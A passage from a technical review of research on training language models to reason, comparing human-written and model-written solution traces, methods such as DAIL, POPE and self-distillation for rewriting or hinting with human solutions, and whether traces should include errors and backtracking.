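The first term on the right reaches its minimum, zero, when q is P_new. With a success rate of 25%, the distance is then log 4, or about 1.4. Wu, Tam and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 2.45 for human solutions on MATH. A model that always gave one particular 100-token human solution with that perplexity would be at a distance of 100 × log 2.45, or about 90. Fine-tuning on many problems moves a model toward this extreme but does not reach it. The proof uses the KL divergence in one direction,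 but the divergence in the other direction predicted forgetting slightly better, explaining 96% of the variation compared with 93%.

A comparison of four training methods on science questions supports the idea. GRPO and simple imitation of correct answers both used fresh samples from the student, and both caused little forgetting. The other two methods used text from outside the student and caused more forgetting, even though one of them also involved learning from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current model, rather than learning from mistakes, protects earlier abilities.

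Model-written text is on-policy only if it comes from the current version of the model being trained. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions with answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The smaller model gained 11.1 points on that task but lost 38.5 points on average on others. When trained with GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing. Training a model on its own correct answers also caused severe forgetting when the team sampled them only once, before training. Forgetting was mild or absent when the team sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The team also found cases in which the KL divergence did not predict forgetting.

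The newest evidence points to the training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) used SFT on off-policy text to teach a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools. A lower learning rate and a smaller batch reduced its score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on earlier ones. The researchers also repeated the Llama experiment on general knowledge and found settings at which SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. On a legal exam, however, when the model could lose no more than three points elsewhere, SFT gained 7.3 points and a method that trains on the student's own outputs gained 18.5.

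Training on unfamiliar text therefore does cause forgetting, but how much depends heavily on the settings. Ren and colleagues used the same default learning rate for nearly all their runs, so a lower rate might have narrowed the gap between human and model answers. Excluding unlikely tokens may work partly for the same reason, because those tokens would change the model most, and leaving them out makes the updates smaller. Joshi and colleagues did not compare human-written with model-written text, so testing this would mean repeating the human-versus-model experiments with settings tuned for each side.

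### Smaller explicit steps

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes every token through the same number of layers. When a trace includes a step, the model can do computation at each token of that step, and later tokens can use the result. Human solutions often skip steps, and the model then has to do that work within the layers that produce the next token.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, illustrate the benefit with 7 × 26. A model that has only ever seen one-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition can still find the answer in four steps:

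1. 7 × 2 = 14
2. 10 × 14 = 140
3. 7 × 6 = 42
4. 140 + 42 = 182

To answer directly, it would have to know the product already or calculate it in one go.

Errors can also build up over more steps in a longer chain. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total error can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially, depending on how sensitive each step is to earlier errors. In a simplified version, each step multiplies the existing error by a and then adds 0.01. After 20 steps, the total is about 0.02 for a = 0.5, 0.2 for a = 1, and about 66 for a = 1.5.

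This theory explains why written steps help a model answer, but there is less evidence that step size explains the gap between human and model traces. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the human solutions into detailed steps while imitating the human style. This raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 43.4% to 50.6%, less than half of the way to the 59.7% it reached with GPT-4's own solutions. On algebra the score rose from 20.6% to 22.3%, compared with 30.2% with GPT-4's own solutions. The expanded algebra solutions were longer than GPT-4's own, averaging 484 tokens to 329, so lack of detail cannot have been the main problem. Asking GPT-4 to write its own solutions in more detail lowered the algebra score to 23.9%. Nvidia's volunteers also documented their thinking at length, and training on their solutions barely improved Qwen2.5-32B. Missing steps probably account for part of the gap on easy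 problems, and possibly for more of it on proofs, which none of these experiments covered.

### The order of the steps

Another possibility is that student models learn mainly how the steps of a long trace fit together. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview in different ways, then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Some changes altered the content of the steps, while others deleted steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from other problems.

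| Traces used for training | Average accuracy on four math benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All "reasoning" keywords removed | 63.0% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 33% of steps deleted | 62.3% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
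| 33% of steps from other problems | 63.7% |
| All steps from other problems | 44.5% |

(The paper prints an average of 56.7% for the untrained model, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters but the content of individual steps hardly does. Heavily shuffling the steps ruins the training data. A student trained on shuffled traces wrote long responses full of reflection, and more than 92% of them began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" before there was anything to reconsider.

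The conclusion about content is weaker, because random noise partly averages out. If a program replaces 70% of digits at random, the right digit appears 37% of the time (the 30% left unchanged plus a tenth of the 70% replaced), and each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A student that fits such data well should still give the right digit the highest probability. When the program replaces every digit, all ten become equally likely, and the student's accuracy collapses. Consistently wrong content might do much more harm than random digits. In the previous section's experiment with invented formulas, accuracy fell steadily as the share of nonsense grew.

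Mild damage of either kind had similar effects. Replacing a third of the steps with steps from other problems did no more harm than using wrong final answers. The published version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, drops the subtitle "Structure, not content, is what matters!", though its abstract still calls structure critical.

Some evidence suggests that structure helps explain the gap between human and model traces. Training the same student on short worked solutions from a public dataset lowered its accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 84.8% to 70.4%, while training it on QwQ's long traces raised it to 89.2%. But the two sets also differ in length and wording.

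#### Does the student need the whole trace?

If order matters this much, cutting a piece out of a trace ought to hurt. But Hwang and colleagues got slightly better results after removing the middle of long traces. They also tried keeping only the beginning or only the end:

| Student | Full trace | Beginning and end | Beginning only | End only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.5% | 75.2% | 73.7% | 71.8% |
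| Qwen3-8B | 65.8% | 67.5% | 62.2% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 52.7% |

For the two smaller students, training on the end of a trace without its beginning was clearly worse than training on the whole trace. The team suggests that a model can fill in the missing middle itself, while the beginning sets up the problem and the end settles the answer. In a check without training, they replaced parts of a trace with text from the untrained model and measured the perplexity of the answer. Perplexity went from 1.54 to 1.52 when they replaced the middle, to 1.56 when they replaced the beginning, and to 1.58 when they replaced the end. These differences fit the team's explanation but are tiny.

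The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, deleting a third of the steps lowered the average by four points, but the whole drop comes from five fewer correct answers on the 30 AIME problems. On the other three benchmarks together, the student did about as well as before. A student can apparently learn from traces with some gaps as long as most steps follow from earlier ones, so completeness doesn't explain why model traces train well.

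### One style, or simply more text

Consistent style is hard to separate from familiarity, because text from a single model usually has both. The Nvidia team suspected that 50 solutions by several people were too varied to learn from. Results with mixed data are evidence against consistency as a general explanation. When Mistral could not solve a GSM8K problem in five attempts, Ren and colleagues used the human solution instead. This mixture of two styles gave 49.1%, compared with 44.9% for Mistral's own solutions alone and 43.4% for human solutions alone. The mixture covered more problems than Mistral's solutions did, which may explain its gain over them. Consistency may still matter when there are only a few dozen examples.

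The effect of quantity is easier to assess. A model can write thousands of traces overnight. With 16,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, Li, Cao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's average from 54.2% to 69.4%, and more traces brought further gains. With QwQ as the teacher, however, 17,000 traces were no better than 7,000. Quantity helps explain why developers find model traces useful, but not why model traces trained better than the same number of human ones, as in Nvidia's comparison of 50 traces of each kind or Google DeepMind's with one solution per problem.

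### When the closest text loses

The result hardest to reconcile with the closeness account comes from Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They trained student models of different sizes on 7,500 MATH problems, using either long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview or short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and averaged the scores on five math benchmarks.

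| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2% | 54.3% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | +13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 19.5% | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 33.1% | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 31.5% | +3.7 |
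| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2% | 54.3% | +3.8 |

The largest Qwen student is the model that wrote the short solutions, so one of its two training sets was its own text. It scored 13.7 points higher when trained on another model's long traces. The short solutions also matched the student's predictions about as closely as text can, because by default the team had the teacher pick its most probable token at every position. The gradient argument predicts that training on such text hardly changes a model, so it causes little damage but also teaches little.

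The smallest students, those with 3 billion parameters or fewer, did worse with the long traces. Li, Yue and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity and knowledge, and found a smaller deficit in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that specialises in mathematics. The evaluation's limit of 16,000 tokens per response may also contribute, because a weak student that imitates long traces may run out of tokens before it answers.

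The pattern was similar but weaker when a stronger teacher wrote the short solutions. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 3.5 points higher when trained on solutions from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model than on those from a 72-billion-parameter one, while students of 7 billion parameters or more did better with the larger teacher. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, which was also the smaller teacher, scored 39.4% when trained on its own solutions and 39.7% when trained on the larger teacher's, so using its own solutions gave it no advantage.

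Mixing long traces with short solutions helped the small students. At a ratio of one to four, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9%, higher than with either kind alone. Li, Yue and colleagues suggest that the mixture is closer to what a small model would write. That might explain why it beats long traces, but short solutions should be closer still, and the mixture beats those too.

#### Predicting which traces suit which student

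Developers would like to choose traces without training a model on each candidate set. Perplexity is the obvious measure, but it seems to predict harm to other skills better than it predicts benefits. When Wu, Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on Python solutions from several models, solutions with higher perplexity generally caused larger drops in performance on other tasks. But Qwen2.5-32B's own short solutions would almost certainly have had lower perplexity than QwQ's long traces, and training on QwQ's traces improved Qwen2.5-32B far more.

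Another measure is what the student can do before training. Li, Cao and colleagues gave several untrained students many attempts at each olympiad problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Training on long traces gave each student about the accuracy it had reached before with 2 to 16 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems in eight attempts, and it gained little from training. This measure can suggest which students will benefit from long traces, but it can't be used to choose the better of two traces for a given student. Perplexity can be used to rank traces, but the ranking seems useful only among traces whose reasoning is about equally good.

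## Can human solutions be rewritten so that a model learns from them?

A model can write familiar traces only for problems it can solve. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model can't learn from it through rejection sampling or RLVR. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 32 attempts at more than half the problems in a widely used training set. Many such problems have human solutions, but imitating them directly tends to make a model worse. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the ideas in these solutions and change their form.

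### Omitted steps and faked steps

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a contest problem in which the goal is to find the sum of all bases b > 9 where the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. The reference solution rewrites 9b + 7 as 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide 56. Because b > 9, b + 7 is greater than 16, so it must be 28 or 56. Then b is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70.

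An expert might write only "b + 7 divides 56, so b = 21 or 49". The omitted steps are true, and a human reader can supply them. Suppose instead that a model is given the answer, 70, in its prompt and has to explain it. It misses the condition b > 9 and finds four bases, 1, 7, 21 and 49, which add up to 78. It then fakes a step to reach the known answer, writing that the two smallest bases "do not work" without giving a reason.

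In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, by Mendes, Park and Ritter, one expert's geometry proof relies on an angle being acute but never shows that it is. A model that expanded the proof supplied the missing argument. In another expansion, the model derived a result with an irrational part and ignored that part because the known answer had none. Adding text repairs omitted steps, but a model that already has the result may fake a step when it fills a gap.

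In *CoTranslator*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate how much worse student models perform when their teacher sees the answer before writing the traces. For the same mathematics questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote one set of traces without the answer, followed by rejection sampling, and another with the answer in the prompt and an instruction to conceal it. The six students averaged 5.5 to 8.6 points lower on six benchmarks when they trained on the traces written with the answer. Threatening the teacher with punishment for leaking the answer made the results worse for all six. Faked reasoning steps may not explain the whole gap, since the two sets of traces could also differ in style.

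Tang and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to translate traces of the second kind into the first. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 21.7% when trained on the untranslated traces and 27.5% on the translated ones, which closed the gap with rejection sampling (27.2%). Translation helped Qwen3-8B much less, raising its score from 34.7% to 36.1%, compared with 43.3% for rejection sampling. The translator learned from 35,700 problems that the teacher had also solved without the answer, so the experiment mainly shows how to get traces for solvable problems with less compute.

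### DAIL: expanding expert solutions

Mendes and colleagues work with problems that the model to be trained has failed. Their method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), uses two copies of that model. The guided copy has the problem and the expert solution in its prompt, and the student has only the problem. They write a trace together:

1. The student proposes the next token.
2. If the guided copy gives that token a probability of at least τ, the token stays.
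3. Otherwise the guided copy samples a token instead.

The team set τ to 0.8. The rule as described gives the student little influence, although the team wanted to preserve the student's natural way of reasoning. Because the threshold is above one half, at most one token can qualify at each position. If the guided copy gives that token probability q and the student gives it s, it enters the trace with probability s + (1 − s)q. For q = 0.9 and s = 0.3, this is 0.93. When no token qualifies, the token always comes from the guided copy. The result is close to sampling from the guided copy alone, with fewer unlikely tokens.

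Even so, the procedure helped Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode. Without it, the model's guided copy kept mentioning the reference solution and rarely corrected itself. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not normally write long chains of thought, did slightly better with traces sampled directly from its guided copy. Its expanded solutions were about four times as long as the human ones.

#### A loss that discourages faked steps

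Ordinary SFT would teach the student any faked steps in these traces. DAIL therefore adds a third copy, the negative reference, which gets the final answer and a list of intermediate results but no argument. For the base problem, its prompt might list 70 as the answer and 9, 7, 56, 28, 21 and 49 as intermediate results. A model with this prompt tends to jump from one number to the next. With P_G for the guided copy's next-token distribution and P_N for the negative reference's, the loss on a trace is

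$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \Big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_G) - \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_N)\Big]$$

The first term pulls the student towards the guided copy, and the second pushes it away from the negative reference. For γ below 1, the distribution that minimises the loss at a single position is

$$P_\theta(v) \propto \left(\frac{P_G(v)}{P_N(v)^{\gamma}}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

for each token v. Mendes and colleagues chose γ = 0.1, which makes the correction gentle. Suppose the guided copy is split evenly between "because" and "so", while the negative reference gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The ideal student then gives them about 0.54 and 0.46. The measured effect is modest too. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard contest-style problems, the trained model solved 46 problems at least once in 128 attempts. It solved 44 without the second term and 41 before training.

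#### More problems solved, but not more often

For the main experiment, the team collected 417 AIME problems from 1985 to 2023 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve in 32 attempts, along with their solutions from an online community. The comparison included GRPO on the same problems, GRPO followed by NuRL (a method that adds hints when attempts fail), and GRPO on DeepScaleR, a general set of over 40,000 problems. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 olympiad-level problems with checkable answers.

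| Training | IMO-AnswerBench, pass@1 | pass@128 | BeyondAIME, pass@1 | pass@128 | AIME 2024–25, pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 33.5% | 4.1% | 41.0% | 9.8% | 51.7% |
| GRPO | 7.7% | 32.8% | 4.2% | 40.0% | 9.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO, then NuRL | 8.0% | 30.8% | 3.3% | 36.0% | 11.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO on DeepScaleR | 7.7% | 27.8% | 4.9% | 27.0% | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| DAIL | 6.4% | 37.8% | 4.3% | 46.0% | 8.8% | 63.3% |

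DAIL had the highest pass@128 on all three benchmarks. On AIME, it solved 38 of the 60 problems (63.3%) within 128 attempts, compared with 31 before training. But its accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) was slightly below the untrained model's on two of the three benchmarks. Yue and colleagues found roughly the reverse for RLVR, which made models more reliable on problems they already solved occasionally, so running RLVR after DAIL would be a natural next experiment.

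Training made the model worse both with direct SFT on the human solutions and with STaR rationalization, in which the model sees only the final answer. After direct SFT, the model did very well on the training problems but badly on new ones, which suggests that it had memorised solutions.

Failing 32 times on a problem does not rule out an occasional success, and GRPO training did produce a few correct attempts at the 417 problems. Mendes and colleagues think the model overfitted to those attempts.

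#### Olympiad proofs

DAIL does not need an answer that a program can check, so the researchers also used it to train the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning models on 669 olympiad proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the United States olympiad team. The trained models used half as many thinking tokens as the original models and reached about the same pass@128.

Two details limit what this shows about learning proofs. The team cut each trace off after 256 tokens because full traces would have been too long, so the students trained only on openings. The tests also allowed at most 4,096 thinking tokens, which is short for these models. The students may mainly have learned to start on a promising route sooner. Compared with distilling a much larger Qwen model using the same number of tokens per example, DAIL scored higher with 512 thinking tokens (18% to 15%) but lower with 4,096 (49% to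 55%).

The method also needs a student that is already fairly capable. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@128 on BeyondAIME stayed at 24%, and its pass@1 fell from 0.64% to 0.47%. On HealthBench, where the guided copy had an expert answer to a medical question and the grading criteria, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.16 both before and after training.

### Inventing the reasoning behind a finished text

A good story or essay contains no solution steps to expand, so *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (Wang, Que et al., 2025) has a model invent a plan that could have led to the finished text. The method, REER, starts with a request, the finished text and a rough plan. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model proposes new versions of one segment of the plan at a time, and the program keeps whichever version gives the finished text the lowest perplexity. The texts came from a Reddit writing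 forum, Project Gutenberg and public datasets, some of which contain model-written text.

The score has a weakness. The probability of thinking of plan z and then writing text y is

$$P(z, y \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

REER's search improves only the second factor, the probability of the story given the plan. A plan that quoted the story's best lines would make the story very probable, but nobody would start with such a plan, so the prompts discourage copying. In mathematics, a trace that states the answer early would score well by the same measure, even if its steps were faked.

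Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 of these plans, each paired with its text, mixed with public reasoning traces. On six kinds of professional and creative writing, graded by Claude 3.7, the model averaged 71.8 points, compared with 75.7 for GPT-4o. It averaged 68.0 when trained on the rough plans instead of the refined ones, and 62.7 when trained on only the public traces. The team did not train a model on the texts without plans, so it is unclear how much of the gain over 62.7 comes from the plans rather than the texts.

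The thinking also sounds more human than its origin justifies, because the prompts asked for phrases such as "Hmm...maybe I can..." to make the plans less formulaic. Without that request, the score for literature and arts fell from 70.6 to 62.0, while most other scores changed little. The drop may only mean that an AI judge scores this style higher.

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to answers from closed models, whose reasoning is hidden. A generator from the Qwen family learns to reconstruct Qwen3.8-Max's traces from the conversation and the answer, while a critic learns to distinguish reconstructed traces from real ones. The two models train against each other for five rounds. The generator then writes Qwen-style traces for another model's answers.

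Wang trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the same 5,000 answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, paired with either Fable 5's own traces or the invented ones. The invented traces led to higher scores on two programming tests, with 68.3% instead of 64.6% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% instead of 52.4% on MBPP+. The HumanEval+ difference is only six problems out of 164, which means little because the model trained on Fable 5's traces had earlier fallen from 66.5% to 33.5% and recovered in the same single run. On MBPP+, the model trained on the invented traces scored higher at all five checkpoints.

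That fits the idea that familiar wording is easier to learn from, although the traces may differ in more than style. A judge rated the invented traces as likely to be genuine, but nobody checked whether their reasoning was sound. Nobody has applied the method to human answers either, though that would only require giving the generator a different input.

### Human solutions as hints

Another approach uses human solutions as hints and computes the loss only on what the model itself writes. Qu and colleagues put the beginning of a human solution in the prompt and ask the model to continue. They look for the shortest beginning with which the model succeeds at least once, then run reinforcement learning on an equal mix of problems with and without hints.

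They tested this on 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in 128 attempts. HMMT is a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

| Training | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| SFT on human beginnings with the model's own endings | 5.1% | 24.5% | 30.1% |
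| Reinforcement learning without hints | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |

The same human solutions thus hurt performance on new problems when used as training targets, but helped when used as hints. Reinforcement learning without hints also made progress, so the model could already solve some of these problems, though rarely. Hints helped most when the team added 1,000 easier problems to the training set. Without hints, pass@1 on the hard problems then dropped to 2.2%, because training concentrated on problems that already earned rewards. With hints, it stayed at 14.0%.

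Qu and colleagues think that practice with a hint helps a reasoning model when the hint is gone because the model often goes back over the given steps, and so learns to reach similar points by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or paraphrase any of the hint. With this instruction, it did better on problems with hints but worse on the same problems without them.

This may explain why NuRL's hints did not help in DAIL's comparison. Mendes and colleagues suspect that their model came to rely on hints, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not habitually revisit earlier steps. The two experiments also used different kinds of hint and different training problems, so this is only a guess.

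Other hints reveal less of the solution. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025), GPT-4o turns a reference solution into three to five increasingly specific hints, starting with general concepts. For the base problem, a general hint might be to look at the remainder when 97 is divided by 17. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) uses the least guidance that produces one correct attempt, and corrects the training update to account for the hint in the prompt.

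### Rewards for single steps

Hints help only if the model then reaches the right answer. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) reward individual steps instead. The model receives the first few steps of an expert solution, then generates private reasoning followed by the next step. The reward is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters in the model's step and the expert's, and T is their combined length. This gives the model a useful signal even if it never finishes the problem. Training on 1,000 hard problems with this method improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whereas SFT on the same data made it worse.

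However, the reward measures wording. If the expert step is "b+7 divides 56", the false step "b+7 divides 65" scores 0.93, while the correct step "56 is a multiple of b+7" scores 0.16. Real steps are longer, which may reduce the problem. The expert solutions in this experiment also came from DeepSeek-R1, not from people.

### Does a hidden solution have to be the right one?

In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the student writes its own attempt, and a guided copy with a reference solution in its prompt goes over it token by token. The guided copy writes nothing. At each position, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the guided copy's, so every token provides a signal even if the final answer is wrong. These are averages on three contest benchmarks from Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*:

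| Student | No training | SFT on the solutions | GRPO, best score | OPSD, after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% |

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, found that giving the guided copy the solution to a different problem worked at least about as well as giving it the right solution, on all three benchmarks and for all three model sizes. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode went from 28.5% to 45.0% with the right solutions and to 55.8% with solutions to different problems. This is evidence against the obvious explanation for the gains, that the solution tells the guided copy which tokens lead to the answer.

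One fixed algebra solution was enough to raise Qwen3-4B's score from 23.2% to 35.8%, and it worked just as well with an error in it (36.0%). But a worked example of 1 + 1 lowered the score to 5.2%, and physics solutions lowered it to 18.7%. Each result comes from a single training run. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026) also replaced the reference solutions, using one of the model's own attempts that agreed with its majority answer. This gave a higher average score than using the correct solutions.

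These students could already solve many problems of the kind they trained on. Much of their gain seems to have come from a better way of working, prompted by an example of serious mathematics. A better way of working is less likely to be enough when the model lacks the key idea, and its majority answer to such a problem would usually be wrong. Mendes and colleagues tried a variant like OPSD on their hard problems and found that it learned extremely slowly. But they did not test DAIL by pairing each of the 417 problems with another problem's solution, a test that would show how much of DAIL's gain depends on the expert's ideas.

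### Is the result still human reasoning?

Several of these methods could use human solutions but have mostly been tested on something else.

| Method | Starting text in the experiments | What the student trains on |
|---|---|---|
| DAIL | Human contest solutions and proofs | A model's expansion of them |
| REER | Stories, essays and answers, some of them model-written | An invented plan and the original text |
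| TraceForge | Answers from closed models | An invented trace and the answer |
| POPE | Beginnings of human solutions | The student's own continuations |
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | The student's own steps |
| OPSD | Traces from a stronger model | The student's own attempts |

In DAIL and POPE, where people did write the solutions, hardly any of their wording remains in the training target, though their approach to the problem may. Qu and colleagues describe a problem that the trained model worked on without a hint, still using ideas from the human solution, such as considering the largest element of a set, but one example can't show how often this happens. Swapping the solutions, as Ichihara and colleagues did, is a better test, because the human approach matters only if a different one would have taught the model something different.

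Rewriting a solution cannot recover the search that led to it. A model could expand the olympiad proof about the rotating line and supply its missing step, but the contestants' failed attempts are not in the proof. The model could invent a failed attempt that might be useful to train on, but it would be the model's own work.

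## Should a training trace include mistakes, backtracking and self-correction?

Some wrong turns in a trace contain no errors. A contestant who tries convex hulls on the rotating-line problem and then abandons them has written nothing false. Someone who lets k start at 0 in the remainder problem, gets 13 and then fixes the range has corrected an error. A trace that lets k start at 0 and reaches 12 through a miscount contains two uncorrected errors.

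Researchers often use "backtracking" to mean both abandoning an approach and correcting an error. A model trained on abandoned approaches learns to search, but one trained on corrected errors may learn to make the errors as well as correct them. Uncorrected errors raise the separate question of whether a trace has to be valid at all.

### The arguments for and against

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the answer. Its chance of getting through 100 steps is

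$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

This problem is familiar from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. The expert's record covers only the situations an expert gets into. After its first error, the learner is in a situation for which it has no examples, so further errors become likely. If every step after the first error is also wrong, the average number of wrong steps in a 100-step trace is

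$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.99^{t}\right) \approx 37$$

If a model makes an error at 1% of steps and recovers straight after each one, it averages one error per 100 steps. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how errors snowball without recovery, and attributes this partly to training data that show the outcome of a decision but not the process. Even imperfect recovery would help a lot. If the same model repairs nine errors in ten, its chance of completing 100 steps with no unrepaired error is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. This calculation is only illustrative, since real errors cluster at hard steps and some do not affect the answer.

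The argument against including errors is that SFT teaches a model to write them, as Simonds and Lau saw with their solver's algebra mistakes. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, also question why a model that should write the step from A to C would learn more from "A to B, no, that was a mistake, A to C" than from the correct step alone.

### Errors with an immediate correction

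Ye and colleagues tested this on program-generated grade-school problems. Each problem defines a network of quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio, and each step of a solution computes one of them. The typical error is to start on a quantity before computing the ones it depends on. The team trained models from scratch on solutions with such errors inserted at random, each followed immediately by a "go back" marker. All training sets had the same number of tokens, so those with more errors covered fewer problems.

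The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations. This is their accuracy on one of the hardest tests, with 23 operations:

| Chance of an inserted error at each step | Ordinary training | Errors left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.3% | – |
| 5% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| 10% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 93.2% |

Leaving errors out of the loss is called masking. In the five-step remainder trace, masking would drop "k runs from 0 to 12" and "So there are 13" from the loss but keep the correction. The wrong steps would remain in the context, so the model would learn to respond to them without learning to write them. Masking made almost no difference here, even though it seems to answer the argument against including errors. Averaged over all tests, the masked and unmasked versions scored within 0.2 points of each other at every error rate.

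The models trained on errors also rarely made them. At an error rate of 20%, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the errors were scattered. Suppose half the steps in the data begin with an error, and a model can compute two correct quantities next or eight wrong ones. Each correct choice then has a probability of 25% and each wrong one 6.25%, so a model that picks the most probable continuation picks a correct one. This would not hold for a systematic error. If most traces on problems like the remainder problem started k at 0 before correcting it, starting at 0 would become the most probable continuation.

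Teaching correction later was much harder. The team fine-tuned models that had trained only on flawless solutions, using LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small additions to them. With an error rate of 20%, none of 14 LoRA settings beat the original 78.3% on this test, and the worst scored 59.4%. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 88.6%, but used as many tokens as the original training.

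Detecting errors was easier than correcting them. A small classifier that read the internal activations of a model trained on flawless data could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. Yet letting the model go back and sample again whenever the classifier detected an error raised the model's accuracy by only about two percentage points. Ye and colleagues conclude that correction is a separate skill, which developers should teach in pretraining. That advice may not apply to models pretrained on the web, which have probably seen some corrections already.

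Real solutions don't come with a list of possible errors, so the team also tried a method that doesn't need one. The program copied the start of a random later step from the same solution, inserted it too early, and then took it back. Average accuracy over all tests rose from 91.8% to 95.5% at a rate of 10%, but fell to 74.6% at 50%. Some of the copied steps were ready to compute, so the program sometimes took back correct work. This may teach a model not to skip ahead when the rate is low, but at high rates it probably teaches the model to abandon good steps.

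### Dead ends in a search

The number puzzle Countdown gives purer examples of dropped approaches, because an attempt can fail without containing a mistake. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, one way to reach 32 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Another attempt might begin with 30 + 4 = 34 and 34 − 3 = 31. Both steps are correct, but they don't lead to 32.

*Stream of Search* trained two 250-million-parameter models from scratch on 500,000 Countdown problems. One was trained on only the direct path to each solution, and the other on complete records of searches by simple programs, including dead ends. Only 57% of these searches succeeded, but the model trained on them solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7% for the model trained on direct paths.

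That comparison gives the search-trained model more chances, because a search counts as a success if the right path appears anywhere in it. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) therefore gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. Their direct-path model could sample several solutions, and a problem counted as solved if any was right. With equal computation, the direct-path model won on Countdown, while the search-trained model won on Sudoku.

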